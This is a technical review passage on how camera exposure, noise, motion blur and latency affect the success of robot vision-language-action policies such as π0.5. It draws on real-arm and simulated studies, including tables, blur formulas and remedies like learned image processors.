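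Clipping happens when a reading would exceed the sensor's maximum. If that maximum is 1, two surfaces that read 0.3 and 0.6 would reach 1.2 and 2.4 after two more stops of light, but the sensor records 1 for both. Darkening the picture later makes both the same grey. Very dark readings lose information more gradually, as noise and rounding blur the differences between them.

### What automatic exposure trades away

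Automatic exposure repeatedly compares the average brightness of recent images with a target and adjusts the shutter time or gain to reduce the difference. A common scheme lengthens the shutter time first and raises the gain once the shutter has reached its limit. As a room darkens, moving things therefore get blurrier, and then the whole image gets noisier, while the average brightness stays about the same.

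The average brightness also depends on what is in view. When a wrist camera passes over a sheet of white paper, the average rises and the auto-exposure loop darkens the whole image, including a can beside the paper. Swapping a dark tablecloth for a white one can also darken the can in the image, even under the same lighting. Automatic white balance has a similar weakness, because it can respond to a wooden table that fills the picture much as it would to a warm lamp.

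### One arm at 519 lux and at 45 lux

Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured both the light in the room and the camera images. The robot was a low-cost SO-101 arm with two ordinary USB cameras, one fixed in front and one on the wrist. It had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface). Two were VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, and two had no language pretraining, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Each policy did ten rollouts in normal light, which averaged 519 lux at the workspace, and ten in low light, which averaged 45 lux.

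The four policies together succeeded in 20 of 40 rollouts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. ACT went from five successes to four, SmolVLA from two to one, and Diffusion Policy from six to seven, while π0.5 stayed at seven. The overall change in success rate was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19.

That interval does not rule out a sizeable effect. Cowling estimates a 19% probability that low light cut average success by at least 10 points, and a 2.4% probability that it cut it by at least 20. With 40 rollouts per condition, a true fall from 50% to 30% would produce a statistically significant result only 36% of the time. For a single policy with ten rollouts per condition, even a fall from 70% to 40% would do so only 12% of the time. Results from ten rollouts are also noisy. Cowling accidentally ran the low-light block for Diffusion Policy twice, ten minutes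 apart. Both runs had seven successes, but their outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as chance would give.

The images explain why low light made so little difference.

| Camera and condition | Brightness (0 to 255) | Contrast | Saturation | Red / green | Blue / green | Sharpness, corrected for brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, training | 157.7 | 24.8 | 0.110 | 1.047 | 0.967 | 14.8 |
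| Front, normal light | 161.3 | 23.5 | 0.162 | 1.063 | 0.933 | 15.7 |
| Front, low light | 155.9 | 24.9 | 0.103 | 1.047 | 0.967 | 17.5 |
| Wrist, training | 163.3 | 40.3 | 0.113 | 1.009 | 0.991 | 185 |
| Wrist, normal light | 161.6 | 34.3 | 0.130 | 1.017 | 0.981 | 133 |
| Wrist, low light | 130.4 | 31.6 | 0.125 | 1.017 | 0.994 | 134 |

From normal to low light, mean brightness fell by 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. These figures slightly understate the change because pixel values are not proportional to light. Converted back to light levels, the pixel values show a drop of about 7% on the front camera and 38% on the wrist camera, although the light at both cameras fell more than tenfold. Measured in stops, the front camera compensated for about 97% of the drop and the wrist camera for about 80%.

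Both cameras were set to automatic exposure and automatic white balance when Cowling checked them after the rollouts. Their gain controls read zero, which suggests that the cameras brightened the images mainly by using longer shutter times, though an automatic mode can apply gain without reporting it. Longer shutter times might have blurred the images, but the wrist camera's sharpness did not change after correcting for brightness. Noise is harder to rule out because the policies received uncompressed frames, whereas Cowling could only measure the recorded video, and video compression removes most noise.

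The study has no control with locked exposure, so the role of automatic exposure is an inference from the settings and the images. It also doesn't show how the four policies perform on dark images, since none of them received any. Cowling ran the low-light tests a day after the normal-light ones, with the lamps off and the daylight screened, so the colour and direction of the light changed along with its level.

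The normal-light images were further from the training images in colour than the low-light ones. On the front camera they were warmer and 47% more saturated than in training, although the room's lux level was almost the same. In low light, the colour ratios matched training to three decimal places. Neither condition is therefore a clean baseline. If warm colours caused a few failures on one day and a dim wrist image caused about as many on the next, the comparison would show no difference.

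These measurements suggest one reason studies disagree about lighting. A real camera can remove most of a lighting change before it reaches the policy, while in most simulated tests the policy would receive the full change. That can't be the whole explanation, because new lighting also cut π0's success by more than half in Lou and colleagues' real-arm tests.

### Changing one camera stage at a time

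Liu and colleagues used simulation to separate the effects of the camera from those of the room. They converted the images that LIBERO renders into approximate raw sensor readings, changed one stage of the processing, and turned the result back into a colour picture. The scene, task and robot state stayed the same. They varied exposure, sensor noise, colour, tone curve and bit depth for six policies, with 2,000 rollouts for most settings. Four of the policies were VLAs, and the other two were world-action models, which build on video-prediction networks.

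They found exposure to be the most damaging of the five. π0.5 succeeded in 97.05% of rollouts with unchanged images, and it tolerated underexposure far better than overexposure. Its success rate was still 95.80% with images four stops too dark, but fell to 32.30% at six stops and zero at seven. With images too bright, the rate was 93.80% at two stops, 34.45% at three and 4.65% at four. Clipping probably explains the difference, since overexposure gives bright surfaces the same pixel value, while underexposure without noise only reduces the contrast between dark ones.

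A camera's raw readings can still contain much of the detail that a dark picture has lost. When the image was seven stops too dark, brightening the finished picture raised π0.5's success rate from zero to 16.85%, while brightening the raw readings raised it to 95.75%. Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps to tone mapping, display encoding and clipping, which remove detail.

Those readings had no added noise, however, and real dim light always brings noise. In a separate test, the group reduced the light, added noise, and then applied enough gain to restore normal brightness. They set the variance of the noise at reading x to 0.0004x + 0.00001, so the signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is

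x / √(0.0004x + 0.00001)

The table applies this formula to a grey pixel that reads 0.2 in full light and sets the result beside π0.5's success rate.

| Light removed | Gain that restores brightness | Signal-to-noise ratio | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stop | 2× | 14 | 96.90% |
| 2 stops | 4× | 9.1 | 96.95% |
| 3 stops | 8× | 5.6 | 96.75% |
| 4 stops | 16× | 3.2 | 83.15% |
| 5 stops | 32× | 1.8 | 9.70% |
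| 6 stops | 64× | 0.9 | 0.10% |

When the group brightened readings underexposed by six stops without adding noise, π0.5 succeeded 96.70% of the time. Gain is therefore a good substitute for light up to a point, after which success collapses within about two stops. On a real robot, that point depends on the sensor, and a cheap webcam could reach it sooner than this simulation does.

Colour and bit depth mattered much less for most of the VLAs. π0.5 averaged 96.53% success over 16 white-balance shifts that tinted the whole image. It succeeded 96.50% of the time with only eight levels per colour channel (3 bits) and 92.25% with four (2 bits). Of the five factors, bit depth had the smallest effect overall. The world-action models were more fragile. One of them, WM4A-Cosmos, succeeded in 89.05% of rollouts under a strong tint in one direction and in none under an equally strong tint in the opposite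 direction.

As with the rankings of scene changes, the severity levels for noise and exposure have no common scale. Noise also reduced π0.5's performance to almost zero, so whether exposure is worse depends partly on how strongly the group changed each factor. On a real robot, low light usually changes both exposure and noise.

### A tone change that seemed to ruin one policy

Qwen3-OFT and Qwen3-PI are VLAs from the same family that produce their actions in different ways. When Liu and colleagues flattened the tone curve to c = 0.34, Qwen3-PI's success rate fell only from 97.65% to 96.50%, while Qwen3-OFT's fell from 97.75% to 15.50%. This suggests that similar policies may differ greatly in how well they handle changes in tone.

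Other results make that reading doubtful. Qwen3-OFT also fell to 16.15% when the image was one stop brighter and to 16.95% when the image's colours were rounded to 6 bits, a change that is hard to see. In each case, it scored about 37%, 1%, 26% and 1% on the four LIBERO suites. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, a Qwen3-OFT policy succeeded in 88.77% of rollouts under the same tone change, compared with 89.08% without it.

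In the tests that restored brightness from raw readings, Qwen3-OFT succeeded 96.65% of the time after a six-stop cut in light but only 16.15% after a milder five-stop cut. Sensitivity to the image can hardly explain why the smaller cut did more harm. A difference between runs in the code or the saved model seems more likely, though the published results can't confirm this. Either way, the 15.50% result is weak evidence about tone. Tone had little effect on π0.5 until it became extreme, with 91.85% success at the flattest setting and 80.10% at the harshest.

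### What an adaptive ISP recovers

Liu and colleagues then built RawVLA, an image signal processor (ISP) that adjusts to the light. It is a network with fewer than 900,000 parameters, and it leaves the policy that receives its images unchanged. RawVLA first merges six consecutive raw frames to reduce noise. It then sets the exposure correction, white balance, colour matrix and tone curve for each new image, based on the brightness and colour of the sensor readings.

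Training pushes RawVLA towards images that lead the policy to produce the demonstrated action, have a fixed average brightness, and match the range of colours in normal simulator images. The last two goals, which resemble automatic exposure and automatic white balance, were essential. With π0.5 in RoboTwin's low light, training on the actions alone gave a success rate of zero, training on brightness and colour alone gave 55.12%, and training on all three gave 63.78%.

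The group tested five levels of simulated light. In LIBERO, the darkest was 4 to 5.5 stops below normal and the brightest was 6 to 8 stops above. RoboTwin's ranges are different, so the same row in the table covers different light levels in each simulator.

| Light, with π0.5 | LIBERO, fixed ISP | LIBERO, RawVLA | RoboTwin, fixed ISP | RoboTwin, RawVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | 3.60% | 38.72% | 17.32% | 25.98% |
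| Low | 59.55% | 89.20% | 51.18% | 63.78% |
| Normal | 96.75% | 96.10% | 70.87% | 67.72% |
| Overexposed | 75.95% | 81.50% | 56.35% | 65.08% |
| Extremely overexposed | 21.75% | 66.65% | 38.40% | 63.20% |

RawVLA helps at every abnormal light level and reduces performance only slightly in normal light. The LIBERO figures are precise because each comes from 2,000 rollouts. Judging by the reported percentages, each RoboTwin figure seems to come from only about 125 to 127 rollouts, although the benchmark specifies 650. That gives a margin of error of up to nine points either way, so the RoboTwin gain in extremely low light could be mostly chance. In extreme overexposure on LIBERO, another learned ISP, RAWild, did better than RawVLA, bringing π0.5 to 75.00%.

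Low light hurt π0.5 more in this benchmark than in the test that changed only exposure. The model succeeded about 96% of the time at three and four stops too dark in the exposure test, but only 59.55% of the time in the benchmark's low light, which was 2.5 to 4 stops darker than normal. The most likely reason is noise, which the benchmark adds and the exposure test did not. The benchmark also dims the simulated lamps instead of scaling the sensor readings, so stops in the two tests aren't exactly equivalent.

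The group trained π0.5 in normal light on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, such as putting flowers in a vase, and ran 50 rollouts per task in each lighting condition. With a fixed camera pipeline, the success rate was 76.5% in normal light and zero in low light, where the images were almost entirely black and the policy did not start moving. With RawVLA, the success rate was 75.0% in normal light and 66.5% in low light, though the robot took longer in low light because it repeatedly corrected its position before a grasp.

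A fixed pipeline is a weak baseline, however. The group did not test an ordinary camera with automatic exposure, which would also have brightened those black images. It might have produced better images, since a longer shutter time collects more light, whereas an ISP can only process the light the sensor has already recorded. RawVLA's advantage would be clearest when the shutter time cannot be increased, for example because the arm moves fast.

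RawVLA has to be trained separately for each policy, and it barely improved the world-action models. Averaged over the five light levels, WM4A-Wan rose from 15.42% to 16.89% and WM4A-Cosmos from 17.54% to 17.68%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models tolerate only a narrow range of images, so even a correction that makes the scene easier to see can push the image outside that range.

### Choosing camera settings for the model

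Automatic exposure aims to produce pictures that look well exposed to people, and these may not be the pictures a network handles best. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) examined the camera settings used for COCO, a photo collection widely used to train object detectors. Where the settings were available, nearly 90% of the photos had short shutter times and ISO values of 800 or less. Four detectors trained on COCO scored about as expected on photos in that range and erratically outside it. Some of the groups outside the range held few photos, so part of the erratic pattern may be chance. The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which several older algorithms for finding distinctive points in an image gave some of their worst results with automatic exposure and gain.

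Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of light and camera settings in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 images from a standard collection on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them to create a dataset called ImageNet-ES. They turned the ceiling lamps on or off and used many combinations of ISO, shutter time and aperture. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, recognised 86.3% of the original images, but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure and 80.1% of those taken with the best of 27 manual settings. Larger models lost less accuracy, but all eleven models tested did better with the best manual setting than with automatic exposure.

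Automatic exposure made accuracy steadier when the lamps changed. Switching them on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points with automatic exposure, depending on the model, and by 11.7 to 18.2 points with the most lamp-sensitive of the 27 manual settings. The advantage over a typical manual setting is smaller.

A glowing screen in a dark room is an unusual scene, and the follow-up study used objects that do not emit light, under six lighting arrangements. In it, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, also introduced Lens, a method that picks the camera settings for each scene by asking which image makes the classifier most confident. It takes a photo x with each candidate setting p, runs the classifier on all of them, and keeps the setting with the highest score:

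best p = argmax over p of [ max over classes c of P(c | x taken with p) ]

The table gives average accuracy over twelve models. The best fixed setting is the one that scored highest on the test photos, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do a little worse.

| Camera control | Photos of a screen | Photos of objects under six lightings |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
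| Best fixed setting | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |

On the harder set, most of the gain over automatic exposure came from using a good fixed setting, and choosing a new one for every scene added only 1.5 points. The images that Lens selected often looked too dark or too bright to a person, so someone tuning a robot's camera by eye may miss the setting that suits the model best.

Lens would be hard to use on a moving robot in its current form. Taking all 27 photos needs 2.41 seconds. Restricting the choice to the 18 fastest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds with no real loss of accuracy on the screen photos, but on the harder set the accuracy of one small classifier fell from 39.6% to 31.4%. Even 0.16 seconds is about five frames at 30 frames a second, and the arm moves during that time. A policy that outputs joint movements also has no class probabilities to use as a confidence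 score. Baek and colleagues add that a badly calibrated model can be confident and wrong.

Frequent changes of setting can also cause problems. In one overexposed LIBERO rollout that Liu and colleagues show, a learned ISP processed each frame separately, so the image's appearance fluctuated between frames and the policy failed. RawVLA, which uses information from earlier frames, kept the images consistent, and the policy completed the task.

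### Locked or automatic exposure

With locked exposure, an object under the same lamp gives nearly the same pixel values every day, whatever else is on the table, but any change in the room's light passes uncorrected into the policy's input. Automatic exposure compensates for most of a change in brightness, but it also responds to changes in the scene's contents and can add blur or noise in dim light.

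The real-robot results fit this description. π0.5 failed every time in low light with fixed camera processing, while on the SO-101 with automatic exposure it succeeded seven times out of ten in both normal and low light. The two tests used different robots, tasks and cameras, and probably different levels of darkness, so comparing them doesn't show how much automatic exposure helps. That would require testing one policy at several light levels with both locked and automatic exposure, which none of these studies did.

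For a robot in a windowless room with constant lamps, locking exposure and white balance is probably better, provided the demonstrations used the same values. Automatic settings would shift in response to tablecloths and passing hands. For a robot near a window, locked exposure is risky because daylight can change by more than the two or three stops that separate a good image from a clipped one. Automatic exposure with an upper limit on shutter time would keep the brightness usable and limit blur, but the images would be noisier in the evening. White balance can stay locked while exposure remains automatic.

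The robot should use the same exposure mode that was used to record the demonstrations. Cowling advises against changing any camera setting between recording and use, even to correct a mistake. The front camera on the SO-101 had its flicker filter set for 60 Hz mains in a country that uses 50 Hz, but it was better to leave it alone because correcting it would have changed the images. Settings can also change by accident, because some cameras return to their defaults when unplugged. Cowling therefore recommends logging exposure mode, gain and white balance with every session, and comparing the images with the training recordings. That comparison would have revealed the warm tint of the normal-light images, which the lux meter did not detect. Locked exposure is necessary regardless of the room only when testing how well the policy itself handles a change in light.

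## What happens when the robot or its surroundings move faster than in training?

Faster movement makes each image blurrier, because things move further while the shutter is open. Objects also shift further between one image and the next, and the scene changes more between when the camera takes an image and when the robot acts on it. Strong blur has made a real arm fail at almost every grasp. But policies also fail on moving objects in simulations with sharp images, often because they act too early or too late.

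### How long the blur is

Take a point at distance Z in front of a camera and X to one side of its line of sight. In the standard pinhole model, the point appears f · X / Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If it moves sideways at speed v while the shutter is open for time t, X changes by v · t. The point therefore leaves a streak of length

b = f · v · t / Z

Suppose a gripper moves at 0.5 m/s, half a metre from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels. The table gives the blur at three shutter times, in the camera's original 640-pixel-wide image and after resizing it to the 224-pixel width that many policies take.

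| Shutter time | Movement while the shutter is open | Blur in the camera image | Blur after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 s | 1.7 mm | 2 px | 0.7 px |
| 1/100 s | 5 mm | 6 px | 2.1 px |
| 1/30 s | 17 mm | 20 px | 7 px |

Resizing hides weak blur, since a streak of up to about three camera pixels fits inside one pixel of the smaller image. Resizing does little for strong blur because the objects shrink along with the streaks. A 6.6 cm wide can covers 79 pixels before resizing and 28 after, and the streak at a 1/30 s exposure is a quarter of the can's width in both images.

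Dim light makes motion blur worse even if nothing moves faster, because automatic exposure lengthens the shutter time. If the camera compensated for the 11.5-fold drop in light described in the previous section only by lengthening the shutter time, a 2-pixel streak would grow to 23 pixels.

The same formula applies when the camera moves and the room stays still. If a wrist camera moves sideways at 0.5 m/s with a 1/30 s exposure, an object 10 cm away leaves a 100-pixel streak, while an object in the gripper stays sharp because it travels with the camera. Turning the camera blurs near and far objects about equally, with a streak of about 10 pixels at 30 degrees per second and the same exposure.

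The same calculation gives an object's shift between images if the time between frames replaces the shutter time. At 30 frames a second, the gripper in the example shifts 20 pixels from one image to the next. A shorter shutter time would remove the blur but would not reduce this shift or the delay between taking an image and acting on it. If that delay is 0.1 seconds, an object moving at 0.5 m/s will have moved 5 cm by the time the robot acts.

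### Restoring blurred images on a real arm

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested how blur affects the policy π0.5 and whether a second network can undo it. They fine-tuned the policy on 193 demonstrations with a six-joint arm, a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Their restoration network, ACO-MoE, corrects both camera images before they reach the policy, choosing one of seven repair modules for each image. They trained this network on pairs of clean and artificially degraded frames from the demonstrations.

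| Condition | Cube into box, no restoration | Cube into box, restored | Cup onto coaster, no restoration | Cup onto coaster, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Motion blur | 1/20 | 19/20 | 2/20 | 16/20 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0/20 | 18/20 | 0/20 | 15/20 |

A program simulated the blur by smearing both live camera streams along a line about 45 pixels long, in images 224 pixels wide, in a new random direction for every frame. With the focal length and distance of the earlier example and a shutter time of 1/30 s, an object would have to move at about 3.2 m/s to leave such a streak. A wrist camera 10 cm from an object would produce it at about 0.65 m/s, so blur this strong is possible in close-ups but unlikely in a fixed camera's view. The simulated blur also persists when the arm stops, whereas a real camera's image sharpens as the arm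 slows down to grasp.

Only the images can explain these losses, because the arm had the same speed limit in every condition and never failed with clean images.

Without restoration, the arm reached the object but did not grasp it. The gripper opened and closed between 4 and 13 times per run, which suggests repeated attempts to grasp. Blur of this strength seems to have left enough detail to roughly locate the object but not enough to line up the fingers. With a streak of about 55 pixels, the arm still moved, but the gripper never opened by more than a millimetre and the cup task failed in all ten attempts. With a version of the restoration network that gave extra weight during training to the gripper and the objects, the cup task succeeded in 19 out of 20 attempts.

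Fang and colleagues also ran the policy on recorded images and measured the error in its predicted joint angles. A 25-pixel blur streak raised the error by 15% and a 67-pixel streak by 134%. Rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression raised it by at most 8%, even at full strength. The 7-pixel streak in the table above is well below the range where blur substantially increased the error.

Blur that comes and goes may matter much less. In one test, the software switched among blur, noise and low light every 20 steps on average. The policy put the cube in the box in all ten attempts without any restoration, although the blur was only slightly weaker than in the test where it succeeded once in twenty attempts. A few unblurred images may be enough to correct the arm's course.

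The group trained and tested the restoration network on the same kind of artificial blur. Real blur differs because near objects smear more than far ones and the direction follows the movement. The results therefore show that the artificial blur can be reversed, but not how well the network would handle blur from a fast arm. Processing time is not an obstacle, since resizing and restoring both images takes less than 10 milliseconds.

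### Blur from a long exposure

Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, produced blur with the camera itself. They lengthened the exposure while adjusting the light, on a low-cost arm with a single wrist camera. The policy was SmolVLA, and its training images contained no motion blur. In a pick-and-place task, the score was 100% at an exposure of 100 milliseconds, 85% at 200, 40% at 300, 15% at 500 and zero at 1,000. (A successful pick earned partial credit.)

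These exposures are far longer than the 33 milliseconds available to a camera that takes 30 frames a second. It is reassuring that a 100-millisecond exposure did no harm, but the arm stopped after every 1.33 seconds of movement while the model computed its next actions, so some of the images may have been taken when it was nearly still. The losses at the longest exposures may not be due to blur alone. A camera with a 500-millisecond exposure can deliver at most two new images a second, and each one mixes the present scene with that of half a second earlier.

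To address this, the group added an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel with microsecond timing. Combining its output with the ordinary images raised the score at 300 milliseconds from 40% to 85% or 90%, depending on the method. It helped much less at 1,000 milliseconds, where the scores were 20% and 25%. The event data is both sharper and more recent than the long-exposure image, so either difference, or both, could explain the improvement.

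### Running a policy faster than its demonstrations

People often demonstrate tasks slowly to avoid mistakes, so a policy that copies them is slow too. *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of speeding up such policies on a real arm with three cameras. The first two tasks were placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cup up to a bowl.

The simplest way to make the robot move faster is to skip actions at run time, keeping only every second or every fourth. Success fell as the group skipped more actions, partly because the arm missed steps that it needed, such as lining up the gripper behind the cup before pushing. The policy also receives a short history of images as input, and the faster arm moved further between images than in any demonstration. The group considers this mismatch the more fundamental problem but did not measure the two causes separately.

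The second way is to thin out the demonstrations before training, so that the spacing between images matches the faster motion. This removes the mismatch, but keeping only every fourth step still sharply reduced success. The arm missed the cup or knocked it, and was already far away by the time the policy responded, so these were mainly failures of control.

However, thinning out a demonstration does not reproduce the blur caused by faster motion. The camera recorded every frame at the demonstrator's pace, and an arm that moves 2.5 times as fast leaves streaks 2.5 times as long. The group did not measure blur, so it could also have caused some of the missed grasps.

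VOLT speeds up only the parts of a task that don't need precision. A vision-language model processes each demonstration video and marks where the robot should keep the original pace, for instance while it grasps a cup or carries a tower of loose blocks. The software then thins out the rest more heavily. Over five tasks, the resulting policies were on average about 2.1 times as fast as ordinary ones, and up to 2.57 times as fast, with similar success rates. In a plug-insertion task, the time fell from 46.1 to 19.3 seconds and success rose from 53% to 63%. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues attribute such gains to the policies making fewer decisions, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up.

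When the group increased the speed until the arm's motor controller could no longer follow the commanded positions, success fell by 29.7% in one task and 29.2% in the other. Better images would not have prevented these tracking errors. The runs were not significantly shorter, because the robot spent time repeating failed movements.

### Objects that move faster or slower

A policy can also misjudge speed when every image is sharp and up to date. For *SWEEP-Bench*, Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) built 80 simulated conveyor-belt tasks and ran each at 13 belt speeds between 0.10 and 0.40 m/s. The simulation pauses while the model computes, so slow computation cannot cause a failure. They fine-tuned eight models on demonstrations covering the whole range of speeds, so none of the test speeds was new.

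Six of the eight policies still did best at medium speeds. The group watched a sample of their rollouts and sorted the failures by hand. The robot acted before the object arrived in 48% of rollouts at the slowest speed, and after the object had passed in 69% at the fastest. The policies had apparently learned the average timing of the demonstrations.

One sharp image cannot show how fast a belt is moving. A sponge at the start of the belt looks the same at every speed, but the right moment to close the gripper depends on the speed. For a policy that receives one image at a time, a faster belt is therefore closer to concept shift than to covariate shift, because the same input now requires a different action.

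Adding images from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier supplies the missing information, but only three of the eight models improved substantially. Average success rose by 39.5 percentage points for DynamicVLA, 26.4 for Fast-WAM and 9.6 for Cosmos Policy, while changes for the other five ranged from −5.6 to +0.9. The three that improved had all processed several frames at a time in their earlier training. The models also differ in design, so earlier training may not be the only reason.

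Honda and colleagues then gave four of the models the true belt speed as an extra input. On a subset of 20 tasks, success rose by 34 points for π0.5 and by 12 to 20 points for the others. When a small network estimated the speed from two images instead, the models kept between 83% and all of that gain. The images therefore contained the speed and the arm could make use of it, but the policies had failed to work it out from the images.

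To test speeds outside the training range, the group trained separate policies on slow, medium and fast belts. All 12 did best at the speeds they had trained on, and outside that range they did worse than policies trained on every speed. At 0.40 m/s, however, π0.5 succeeded in 39% of rollouts after training only on fast belts and in 19% after training on the full range, even though the full range included three times as much data.

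Tests of π0.5 on a real conveyor, with the arm moving while the model computed, gave similar results. The score, which gives half a point for touching the target, was 31 out of 100 with past images alone. It rose to 80 when the model was also given the true belt speed and to 66 with the estimated speed, each over 120 trials. In the picking task, the policy without speed input closed its gripper at about the same place whether the belt ran at 0.05 or 0.20 m/s.

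### Images that are out of date

On a real robot, the scene keeps changing while the model computes. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, measured what this costs by adding fixed delays to a simulation with moving targets. Their policies predict several actions from one image, and the robot carries out the first H of them before it switches to a new set. If the computation takes as long as L actions, the average age of the image behind an action is

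s = (H − 1)/2 + L

control steps. With five actions per image and 20 steps a second, the image is on average 100 milliseconds old even if the computation takes no time. A computing delay of 100 milliseconds doubles that to 200, during which a target at 0.1 m/s moves 2 cm.

At that target speed, the extra 100 milliseconds of delay lowered π0.5's success at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success at picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. In the plate task, the bowl has to land within a zone about 3 cm wide, so a 2 cm error uses up most of the tolerance. When the targets were almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points.

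Part of the loss has nothing to do with the images. In the basic set-up, the arm stops while the model computes, and these pauses make it slower to catch up with a moving target. Wen and colleagues separated the two causes by treating a delay as if it made the target move faster, by a factor

λ = 1 + a · (s − s₀)/s₀ + b · I/H

where s₀ is the average image age without the delay, I is the number of steps the arm spends waiting, and a and b are fitted to each task. For π0.5 and the bowl on the plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A 100-millisecond delay then gives λ = 1 + 0.33 + 0.13 = 1.46, so a plate at 0.1 m/s is about as hard to hit as one at 0.146 m/s without the delay. For pulling open a moving drawer, a is −0.03 and b is 1.41, which puts the whole loss down to the pauses. The formula predicted π0.5's success at untested delays with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points, but it worked poorly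 for GR00T N1.7, which already struggled when the targets started in new positions.

The robot can avoid the pauses by carrying out actions already computed while the model computes new ones. In one version of this, the images are as old as they are with pauses, so any improvement must come from steadier motion. With a 200-millisecond delay and a basket moving at 0.1 m/s, this version raised π0.5's success rate at dropping a package into the basket from 48.5% to 81.5%.

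### Sharp images or recent ones

A remedy for blur can make the delay worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*, trained a policy on synthetic images for a Unitree G1 humanoid, which walks and carries boxes using a camera on its head. They found that motion blur can degrade the policy's predictions, especially when the robot bends down quickly, and they dealt with it in two ways. During training, they added mild artificial blur to some of the images. On the robot, the software keeps the last 0.3 seconds of images and passes on the one with the highest sharpness score,

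S(I) = Var(∇²I)

The Laplacian ∇²I is large where brightness changes abruptly, as at a crisp edge, so a blurred image gets a low score. Noise and busy textures also raise the score, so the software could choose a grainy image over a cleaner one, or an older image because it happens to show a cluttered shelf.

The chosen image can be up to 0.3 seconds old when the model starts processing it. A head moving at 0.5 m/s would travel up to 15 cm in that time. The robot's joint readings are the latest available, so the image and the readings can come from different moments. Computing and sending a new plan takes another 63 milliseconds, and the robot replans about 1.8 times a second. The last action before a new plan can therefore be based on an image about 0.9 seconds old. Using an older image may be a good trade-off in a still room, but probably not on a conveyor belt.

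The humanoid picked up a box from the floor, which requires bending, in 16 of 20 attempts in a laboratory and 18 of 20 in an apartment. The group did not test it without the blur handling, so we don't know how much either measure contributed. Zhai and colleagues tested a stronger form of augmentation, which applied random darkening and directional blur to 80% of the training data, but only in dim light. It raised average success from 47.9% to 51.7%.

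A more direct way to test whether blur is the problem on a particular robot is to shorten the shutter time, add enough lamps to keep the images equally bright, and run the robot at the same speed. If the success rate recovers, blur was the cause, because the spacing between images and the delay have not changed. If it does not, adding a small artificial delay shows how sensitive the task is to timing, and a log of commanded and actual joint positions shows whether the arm is keeping up.

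## Why does simulation hide many of these failures?

A policy can score well in simulation and still fail with a real camera. Most simulators draw sharp, clean images and do not model the camera. The training and test images often come from the same simulator, and the same code usually prepares both. Simulation can also make a change in lighting look more harmful than it would be on a robot.

### The simulated path and the real one

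Write s for the scene, r for the renderer (the program that draws the simulated image) and g for the training-time preprocessing. A policy that a group trains in simulation receives

- in training: g(r(s))
- in a simulated test: g(r(s′))
- on a robot: g′(c(s′))

where s′ is the new scene, c is the real camera and g′ is the code on the robot. A perturbation benchmark varies s′ but keeps r and g fixed, so its scores cannot reflect a difference between r and c, or between g and g′. Training on real images puts c into the training data, but a simulated test of that policy still uses r.

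### What renderers leave out

A typical robotics simulator renders a sharp, noise-free image where a real camera with a long exposure would record heavy motion blur, as Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *VisionSIM*. The renderer computes each image for a single instant, so nothing moves during the exposure. The simulator usually has no automatic exposure that needs time to settle after a lamp goes on, and its images reach the model without JPEG or video artefacts.

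Many cheap cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor row by row, so the bottom of the picture shows a slightly later moment than the top. If reading takes 20 milliseconds, a gripper moving sideways at 0.5 m/s travels 1 cm in that time. With the focal length and distance from the previous section's example, a vertical edge that spans the whole picture would slant by 12 pixels, whereas a renderer draws it upright.

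When simulators do add noise, they often add the wrong kind. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that many use Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, although real noise varies with light, temperature and motion and can persist from one frame to the next. In the noise formula that Liu and colleagues used, described earlier, brightness alone changes the variance 18-fold, from 0.000018 for a dark pixel that reads 0.02 to 0.00033 for a bright one that reads 0.8. A single fixed variance therefore makes the shadows too grainy or the bright areas too clean.

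Adding a camera model afterwards is difficult if the simulator outputs only finished images. The images Liu and colleagues got from MuJoCo, the physics engine behind LIBERO, were 8-bit colour with the tone curve already applied. They reversed the tone curve and the standard colour encoding, then divided out fixed colour gains, but could not recover highlight detail lost in the 8-bit images. RoboTwin uses a different simulator, SAPIEN, which provides brightness values from before tone mapping.

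VisionSIM renders a clean sequence once and then passes it through a sensor model that adds noise, motion blur, saturation and rounding, with adjustable exposure, gain and ISP settings. Realistic blur needs many frames within each exposure, so the software renders some of them and fills in the rest with a video interpolation network. The listed effects for colour cameras do not include rolling shutter. No robot acted on the images in the published case studies, so these studies don't measure how far a policy's score would fall with a more realistic camera.

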